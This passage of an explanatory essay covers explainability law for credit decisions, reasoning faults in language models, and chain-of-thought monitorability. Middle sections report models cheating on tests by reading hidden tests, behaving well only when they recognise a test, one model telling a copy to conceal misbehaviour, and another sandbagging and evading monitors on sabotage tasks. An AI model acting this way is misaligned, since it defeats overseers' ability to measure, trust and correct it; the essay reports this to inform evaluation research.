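A post-hoc explanation could serve the same purpose if it identified the right inputs, but if it identified the wrong ones, he would waste his appeal correcting an entry that made no difference.

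### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors that the lender's system actually scored. A lender may, for example, name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed. With an additive model, a lender can find these by subtraction. If an applicant got 30 points fewer than that average for existing debt and 4 fewer for length of employment, the lender would name debt first.

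The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the problem was that the applicant had moved recently. Naming the factor helps the applicant spot a wrong entry, but not work out how much would have to change.

The CFPB once went further, telling lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who relied on post-hoc explanations had to be able to check that those explanations were accurate, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, CFPB (2023) rejected the practice of picking reasons from the bureau's sample form when those aren't the real reasons.

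CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer law group that is helping to sue the CFPB over the 2026 rule, argues that the withdrawal changes little. Guidance never had the force of law, and a court can still find its reasoning persuasive. That seems right about the basic duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation and isn't among the three main 2026 changes Mondaq describes. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's warning that a model may be too complex to explain accurately. American law therefore requires lenders to give true reasons but not to use an interpretable model, though a lender using a black-box model may find it harder to show that its reasons are true.

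**Automated decisions in the European Union.** The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

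The court suggested that a company might meet this standard by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A complex formula would not meet it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling requires an explanation but lets companies use a black box. Publishing a readable model wouldn't necessarily satisfy the ruling, since the customer might not be able to follow the formula. The explanation has to describe what the company actually did, so a plausible one that doesn't match the model should fail.

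Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. The transparency requirement comes closest to requiring an interpretable model, but it doesn't prescribe any type of model, and it protects the bank that uses the system rather than the applicant.

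Under Article 86, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right can apply even when a human made the final choice, a case the GDPR right often doesn't cover. Article 86, too, requires only an explanation.

Article 13 doesn't apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The start date for Article 86 is less clear. It is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only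 high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in that chapter, so a rejected borrower may not be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

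## Language models that are right for the wrong reasons

Credit law requires lenders to give reasons that match how they actually decided. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often produce reasons along with their answers, in a chain of thought, which is written working that a reader can check line by line. Most benchmarks grade only the final answer, because a computer can compare two numbers instantly, while checking an argument takes an expert or another language model.

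### Grading the answer and grading the steps

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find 15% of 80. The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12. The answer is right because two mistakes cancel out. The model used 0.2 instead of 0.15 for 15%, and it got 12 instead of 16 when it multiplied 80 by 0.2.

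Someone who grades only the answer gives this full marks, even though both steps are wrong. If the model had multiplied correctly, it would have answered 16 and scored nothing, so answer grading rewarded it for making a second mistake.

Training can also reward correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to problems, and the training program adjusts it to make rewarded outputs more likely. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) notes that current methods base the reward on a clearly marked final answer. A solution whose errors cancel out therefore gets the same reward as a sound one. The paper also describes a model that correctly found that every even number solved a problem, but put only the number 2 in the box for its final answer. It attributes this mistake to training models to give a single boxed answer.

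Unsound reasoning matters even when the answer is right, because the same method may fail on the next problem. Suppose a model has to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. It tries a = b = 1, gets 2 and stops. The answer is correct, but one case doesn't prove that the inequality holds for all a and b. If the problem is a + 4b ≥ C√(ab), the same method gives 5, but the right answer is 4, as a = 4 and b = 1 show. A model that always tried a = b = 1 would still score well on a benchmark made up mostly of problems like the first.

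Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how much correct answers with faulty working inflate language models' scores. They had olympiad medallists write 200 new inequality problems. One language model checked each answer, and four others checked the working for four faults: generalising from a few cases, leaving out a justification, using rough decimals where the argument needs exact values, and miscalculating. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five checks.

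| Model | Right answer | Right answer, sound steps | Share of right answers that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Grok 3 mini had the most correct answers of the 29 models tested, but o3 had the highest number of sound solutions. The researchers limited how long the models' working could be, which hurt o3's performance. With a higher limit, about 31% of o3's solutions passed every check.

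Some failures are less serious than others. By far the most common fault was a missing justification, which 85% of solutions had, and a model that leaves out a step may still have the right idea. The judges also made mistakes. The one that checked calculations agreed with human graders only 71% of the time, though the other three agreed at least 91% of the time. But even if the judges wrongly failed a fifth of sound solutions, Grok 3 mini's true score would be only 7.5%.

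The gap is smaller in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), which uses human graders and a wider range of contest problems. When a correct proof was required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 8% lower than its final-answer accuracy, and o3's was almost 30% lower. Inequality problems may be unusually easy to answer by trying a few numbers.

### How often small models do this

Advani looked for the same fault in three models small enough to run on ordinary computers, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The models answered school mathematics problems, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. They produced 10,734 traces, each containing the written working for one question.

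Three other language models rated each reasoning step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani took the majority rating for each step, averaged these ratings over the whole reasoning trace, and called the trace flawed if the average was below 0.8. By this standard, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. The rate was highest on the questions that combine several facts, averaging 68%.

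Whether a trace counts as flawed depends partly on its length. A two-step trace with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and fails, while a five-step trace with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes, even if every later step depends on the wrong one. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim can ruin a proof even when every later step follows from the one before. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss this kind of failure.

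The ratings are also uncertain. The three judges agreed fairly well on 500 steps, scoring 0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but judges prone to the same mistakes would also agree. Advani worked alone. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about larger or newer ones.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used a stricter judge and found far fewer faults. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, had the correct solution to each mathematics problem and looked for the first error in each trace. It found an error in the traces for 34 of 709 correct answers from a Qwen model (5%), 120 of 733 from a Llama model (16%), 72 of 508 from a Mistral model (14%) and 5 of 102 from Phi-4 (5%). A single error anywhere in a trace counted, so a more lenient definition doesn't explain the lower rates. In some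 of these traces the model being judged may have noticed and corrected its error, in which case it wasn't really right for the wrong reasons.

The researchers used only problems that a model solved some of the time, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. But the figures differ so much that Advani's 50–69% is better evidence that the fault exists than of how common it is.

In Advani's experiments, asking models to critique or verify their own working worsened the step ratings in 78% of the conditions, while giving them passages with the relevant facts usually improved the ratings. Those passages were always the right ones, which a real search would not guarantee. Self-checking may work better in stronger models. When Sheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro criticise and revise its solutions to 40 problems, the share that passed every check rose from 43% to 48%, a gain of two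 problems.

### Proofs by stronger models

In early 2025, the best models rivalled top human contestants in competitions with numerical answers but could hardly write a proof. Petrov and colleagues gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the solutions. The best model averaged 30% (12.6 points out of 42), and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. The models often found a pattern in small cases and stated that it always held. They also nearly always presented the problem as solved, while human contestants usually know when they have failed.

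A year later, the best models could write these proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives results from MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. Language models first graded the solutions to the 2026 olympiad, and people then reviewed every one.

| Model | Final-answer contests | 2026 olympiad proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
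| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |

The first two columns cover different problems, so we can't subtract one from the other to find how many right answers had faulty reasoning. But they show that a model's score on answers is still an unreliable guide to its score on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on answers and 21 points worse on proofs. With only six olympiad problems, small differences in the second column mean little.

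For the last column, the researchers took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent papers, altered them to make them false, and asked each model for a proof. Any proof of a false statement must contain an error, but Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have one for about 95% of the statements, and GPT-5.5 for 28%.

How often a model claims to prove false statements affects how much a reader should trust its proofs of true ones. Suppose half the statements a mathematician asks about are true, and a model claims to prove 95% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones. A claimed proof is then no evidence that the statement is true. If a model claims to prove 90% of the true ones and 28% of the false ones, a claimed proof raises the chance that the statement is true from 50% to 76%, but the mathematician still has to check the steps.

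The gap between correct answers and correct proofs can also be larger in research mathematics than in contests. For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), which now includes results for 2026 models, mathematicians wrote 77 problems and graded the models' proofs. GPT-5.4 gave a complete solution to 49% of the problems but scored 75% on short follow-up questions with definite answers. Only 45 of the problems have such questions, so some of the difference may be because the two scores cover different sets of problems. The graders found a basic misunderstanding of some mathematical concept in 10% of all the models' solutions.

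### Who checks the steps

Experts can't read millions of solutions, so other language models usually grade the steps. In early 2025, these models graded proofs poorly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the grading scheme and a correct solution for each olympiad problem, and two of them gave scores up to 22 times as high as the experts' scores. o3-mini gave 19.5 points out of 42 to one set of solutions that the experts gave 0.9.

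The best graders have improved a lot. On the 2026 olympiad, GPT-5.4's grades for three models' solutions were all within one percentage point of the human-reviewed grades. But Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own solutions 58.9%, compared with a reviewed score of 47.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own 85.7%, compared with 74.4%.

Solutions are easier to grade when the right answer is known. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) use problems with known answers, but they count a solution only if every step also follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. This second check is meant to remove solutions that reach the right answer by luck. In a sample of 200, the two checks together gave the right verdict on 93.5%, judged against GPT-5.4's grades after people had settled the disagreements.

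A model may also fail to recognise its own bad argument. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, then asked each model to judge what it had written. Agreement between the two stages, corrected for chance, averaged 0.58. If guessing would be right half the time, the stages agreed in about 79% of cases. Scores ranged from about zero for GPT-5 to a perfect 1 for the older GPT-4o. A low score could mean that the model missed the flaw or that it never wrote a flawed explanation, so the test can detect inconsistency but can't identify which stage failed.

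Consistency doesn't guarantee quality either. In a medical test, the same researchers found that more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes physicians had identified.

### An economics exam with irrelevant passages

Another way to test reasoning is to change something that should make no difference. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one correct answer and a worked solution. A second version of each problem had an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. For instance, a question about the price a monopolist should charge might mention what the firm once paid for its headquarters. (That example is invented, because Akimitsu keeps the problems private.)

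Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain, which gave 45,402 usable responses. A language model graded them against the worked solutions, and a second one agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. These are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation:

| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
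| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Accuracy fell by 13 points, but the explanations were almost as coherent as before. Someone who checked only that the model had explained itself and that its conclusion followed from the explanation would have noticed almost no difference. To see that the reasoning went wrong, a reader needs the correct solution or the other version of the problem.

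Across all the prompts, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate without the passage, but their accuracy fell by about as much as that of the others (11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models that have no such mode). Accuracy fell most, by 17.6 points, on the quarter of problems that a model had rated easiest, where people might be least inclined to check its answers. It fell by 6.1 points on those the model had rated hardest. This difference is partly because models never solved many of the hardest problems even without the passage, so the passage could not lower their accuracy on those problems.

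*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classes this kind of result as a robustness failure, in which performance looks adequate but is unstable. Many of the correct answers behind the original score of 62.2% depended on the problem containing no distracting passages. Students might also lose marks to such passages, so the drop alone doesn't show that models reason worse than people.

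The table gives little evidence that most right answers on this exam had incorrect reasoning. Reasoning was correct almost as often as the answers were, and the 4.3-point difference is smaller than the 6.8% of responses that gave no explanation, which Akimitsu counted as incorrect reasoning. However, the difference is only the minimum share of responses that were right for the wrong reasons. The share would be higher if some responses reasoned correctly but gave the wrong answer.

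### Answers seen in training

A model can also be right because the answer was in its training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmark problems are posted, often with solutions. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its problems appear in a model's training data.

Suppose a model can solve half of all new problems of some kind, but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 problems in a benchmark. It gets those 30 right and half of the other 70, so it scores 65% on the benchmark but only 50% on the new problems its users give it. Grading the steps of its solutions would not necessarily reveal the memorisation, because the model may have memorised a sound solution along with the answer.

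The main defence is to use problems that the model can't have seen. Petrov and colleagues began testing models within hours of the 2025 olympiad's release, Sheng and colleagues commissioned new problems, and Akimitsu shares the economics exam only with researchers who agree not to publish it or train on it. New public problems don't stay unseen for long, so MathArena keeps replacing its contests with newer ones. Private problems stay unseen longer, but outsiders can't easily check them for mistakes.

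### When a model cheats on the test

Models that write and run programs can also get a good score by exploiting the test itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task would take a person.

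METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

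To see why the treatment of such attempts matters so much, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, completing two honestly, cheating on five and failing three. The last column gives METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Success in the example | METR's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71 hours |
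| Count as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours |

The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%. In the example, tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first two rules but within it under the third.

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for a buyer who wants working software, since a program that passes a test by reading the answer is useless. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might have solved the task legitimately if the bug it exploited had not been there. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate had a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

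METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Good behaviour that depends on the test

Safety tests check how a model behaves, for example whether it follows a rule when breaking the rule would help it finish a task. A model may follow the rule because it treats the rule as binding, or because something about the situation indicates a test. If it follows the rule only when it detects a test, it is behaving well for the wrong reason, and it may break the rule once people start using the model.

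Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, testers will see it break the rule in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the scenarios. In real use, it will break the rule 10% of the time, assuming it never mistakes a real situation for a test.

METR saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol could recognise tests. It reports "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", but gives no rate. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated openly. METR found that openness somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that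 OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Testers could compare the model's behaviour in scenarios it identifies as tests with its behaviour in those it doesn't. In the example above, the rate would be zero in the first group and 10% in the second. But testers would have to know which scenarios the model had recognised as tests, and its chain of thought may not show this. A more direct method is to run the same scenario twice, once with the signs of a test and once without, as Pfungst did when he hid the questioner from Clever Hans. This works only if the testers know which signs the model uses, because a scenario that looks realistic to people may still contain something a model can recognise.

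## What readable reasoning costs in language models

A model's chain of thought can help reveal that it has recognised a test or cheated on a task, but only if the text reflects what produced the model's behaviour. Developers may have to give something up to preserve that connection.

A hospital that distrusts a neural network can replace it with an additive model that predicts about as well. Companies can't do the same with a chatbot, because nobody has built an interpretable language model of comparable ability. They can only choose how to train, design and run their language models. They can try to keep the written reasoning honest and easy to follow, or to build a model whose internal workings people can read.

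### Planting a hint

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer, whether or not that process was correct. If a model finds 15% of 80 through two cancelling mistakes, its chain of thought is faithful if it includes both of them. A model that copied the answer can still present a flawless derivation, which would be unfaithful.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe several ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. It may hide information in its choice of words. No single test catches all of these. Researchers can alter some of the steps to see whether the answer depends on them, or reword the text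 to see whether the exact wording matters. To catch invented justifications, they often plant a hint.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, which Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and extends. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when it sees the hint, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is then

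switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. The low rates from 2025 therefore don't hold for every model that reasons in writing.

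These percentages are less exact than they look. Young found that three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours answer C, reconsiders C and finds a sound argument for it. That argument may have produced the answer, even if the model never mentions the professor.

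A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will miss most of them.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may depend on the hint's effect. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A low acknowledgment rate on exam questions is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would write down a plan to do something dangerous.

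### The monitorability tax

For safety, it often matters more whether a monitor, usually another language model, can catch misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought than whether the chain is perfectly faithful. Monitoring doesn't require perfect faithfulness, since a chain that omits a professor's opinion may still reveal a plan to look up the hidden tests. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything they would need to reach the same output. The leading models they tested did well on both.

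OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Pressure on the reasoning text during training can make that text less honest, so a developer may choose not to apply it and go without whatever improvement it would have brought.

Developers can also give up performance for readable reasoning when they choose a model's design. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that models that reason in internal numbers rather than words limit what people can see, even if training has put no pressure on the text. Davies and Bearman think such designs could be significantly more efficient and capable, so a developer who avoids them may fall behind.

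In principle, a developer could instead run a smaller model for longer. A standard language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each word, and a smaller model can do less, so it may have to work through more of a hard problem in writing. Suppose a large model costs 10 cents per 1,000 words and solves a problem in 500 words, while a small one costs 2 cents per 1,000 words and needs 5,000. The large model costs 5 cents per problem and the small one 10 cents. With the small model, the user loses no accuracy but pays twice as much and probably waits longer. The extra text doesn't necessarily reflect the model's reasoning more faithfully, though. In Anthropic's experiment, the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones.

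Readable reasoning may sometimes involve little or no loss of performance. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reasoning can become easier to monitor as a by-product of training on problems with checkable answers. But when the researchers let models use longer texts during training, performance could rise while the gain in monitorability shrank.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking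 text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety documentation, which reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Shorter outputs therefore don't fully explain the decline. Davies and Bearman add that, according to the same document, Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning.

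OpenAI also says Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flagging system relies partly on the chain of thought, a model could get fewer flags by writing less there about its misbehaviour, without behaving any better.

The reason for the decline is uncertain. Press reports say Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can reason more before it writes anything. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer see any of the reasoning.

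Other developers have reported similar difficulties. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the new model's reasoning was still legible. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. The good scores Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 may not hold for the newest models.

These reports don't show how much ability a model loses by being easier to monitor. To measure that, OpenAI would have to build a version of Astra that is as easy to monitor as Sol and compare its abilities with those of the current Astra. OpenAI does say that it now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers have the model use tools, and that this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

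### Removing most of the connections

The other approach is to build a model whose internal workings people can follow. In an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, nearly every unit is connected to many others, so any one calculation is spread across much of the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models at OpenAI with most of those connections missing, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest connection weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

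The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still perform it. They froze every other unit at its average value so it carried no information about the case. At the same level of general ability, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

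One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. An early layer contains one unit that detects any quotation mark and another whose sign shows which kind it is. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the units in such circuits and left the rest of the network alone, which shows that the model needs those units for the task.

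Another circuit was right for the wrong reasons. The model had to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. It chose by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text instead of counting the open brackets. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and every other symbol as 0, two opening brackets in a text of ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. In a text of 100 symbols, two brackets give only 0.02, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short simple one. The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

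Transparency exposed this shortcut, and unlike with the asthma rule, the discovery did not depend on the pattern looking odd to an expert. But each circuit took a researcher about a day to understand, and the team did this for only three tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

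Removing more connections from a model of a given total size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability.

The trade-off between ability and readability improves with scale. If a network grows while its number of remaining connections stays the same, each unit has fewer connections and more arrangements are possible in training, so both predictions and readability improve. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of remaining connections, and they don't expect this method to produce interpretable versions of the most capable models. They suggest using sparse models to study patterns that ordinary models may share.

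### Predicting words through named concepts

A concept-based language model works much like the bird classifiers that score "hooked beak" before naming a species. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), models that must pass everything through named concepts lose performance, so newer designs add a second channel for information the concepts miss. The loss can be small on some tasks. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports performance within 1% of black-box models.

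Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea on a larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. To fill in a word, Steerling gives each candidate a score:

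score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are patterns the model learned on its own, and the remainder is whatever neither kind captures. Each score uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

The company reports that concepts supply 87.6% of the scores, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contribute 2 points to a word's score, unnamed concepts 5 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 7/8, or 87.5%, although named concepts supply only a quarter of the score. Removing the remainder would, by definition, raise the concepts' share to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this but kept the remainder because the model lost too much ability without it.

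They also compared Steerling with six ordinary models of similar size. The first column gives average scores on seven standard tests, and the second gives the averages without the two mathematics tests.

| Model | All seven tests | Without mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 71.1% |
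| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The six models average 57.8% on all the tests, about six points more than Steerling. Steerling beats two of them overall but comes last when the mathematics tests are excluded. Its developers emphasised mathematics late in training.

The table doesn't isolate how much the concepts lower the scores, because the other models were trained with between 2 and 16 times as much computing and on different data. Their scores come from their developers' reports, so the testing conditions may differ too.

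Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with smaller models, which they trained with and without concepts on the same data. By their estimates, a tenfold increase in computing reduced the prediction loss of ordinary left-to-right models by about 13% and that of the versions with concepts by about 15%. The researchers attribute this difference to the size of the concept library rather than to concepts eventually improving a model. The library was the same size in every model and took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest, which therefore started at a disadvantage. The experiments give no sign that concepts worsen prediction more as models grow, but they don't establish how large the effect is at 8 billion parameters.

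Users can edit Steerling by strengthening or suppressing a concept, much as a doctor can edit the asthma term. In an early version, strengthening a concept made it show up more clearly in the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 compared with 0.91 out of 2), but the text was much less fluent (0.97 compared with 1.59). Further training raised the edited text's concept score to 1.25 and its fluency score to 1.06.

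### How this compares with tables of data

On average, the six ordinary models make about 13% fewer mistakes than Steerling. That looks similar to the gap on tables, where the best pretrained model had about 17% less error than an EBM, but much of Steerling's gap may come from its smaller training budget. The six models are small and date from 2023 to early 2025, so Steerling trails the best available language models by much more.

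Steerling is also less transparent than an EBM. Like the concept models for images, it shows only the last step of its calculation, and an ordinary transformer determines which concepts apply. A sparse transformer can show a complete calculation, as an EBM does, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. On tabular data, an EBM performs only a few per cent worse than boosted trees.

A simple model is also less likely to match a complicated one on language than on tabular data. Noise and limited data favour simple models on many tabular datasets, but Steerling's developers trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens, which is enough text for a model to reliably learn far more complicated patterns.

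## When a small loss of accuracy is worth accepting

A transparent model can match the best black box, but on many tabular datasets it is slightly less accurate, and its users have to decide whether the benefits justify the extra mistakes. If they want protection against hidden faults, they can measure both the gain and the loss by counting errors.

### Counting the errors

Take two models that will each make 10,000 decisions. Going by their test scores, the black box will make 800 errors and the transparent model 950. Each model also has a probability p of containing a hidden fault, such as a shortcut, that adds 1,200 errors in use. If the transparent model has a fault, there is a probability d that someone notices it and removes it in time. Nobody finds the black box's fault. The expected numbers of errors are

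black box: 800 + 1,200p

transparent model: 950 + 1,200p(1 − d)

The transparent model makes fewer errors when 1,200 × p × d is more than 150, which means p × d must be more than 0.125. If inspection catches half of all faults, the fault has to be more than 25% likely.

| Chance of a fault (d = 0.5) | Black box, expected errors | Transparent model, expected errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 920 | 1,010 |
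| 25% | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 40% | 1,280 | 1,190 |

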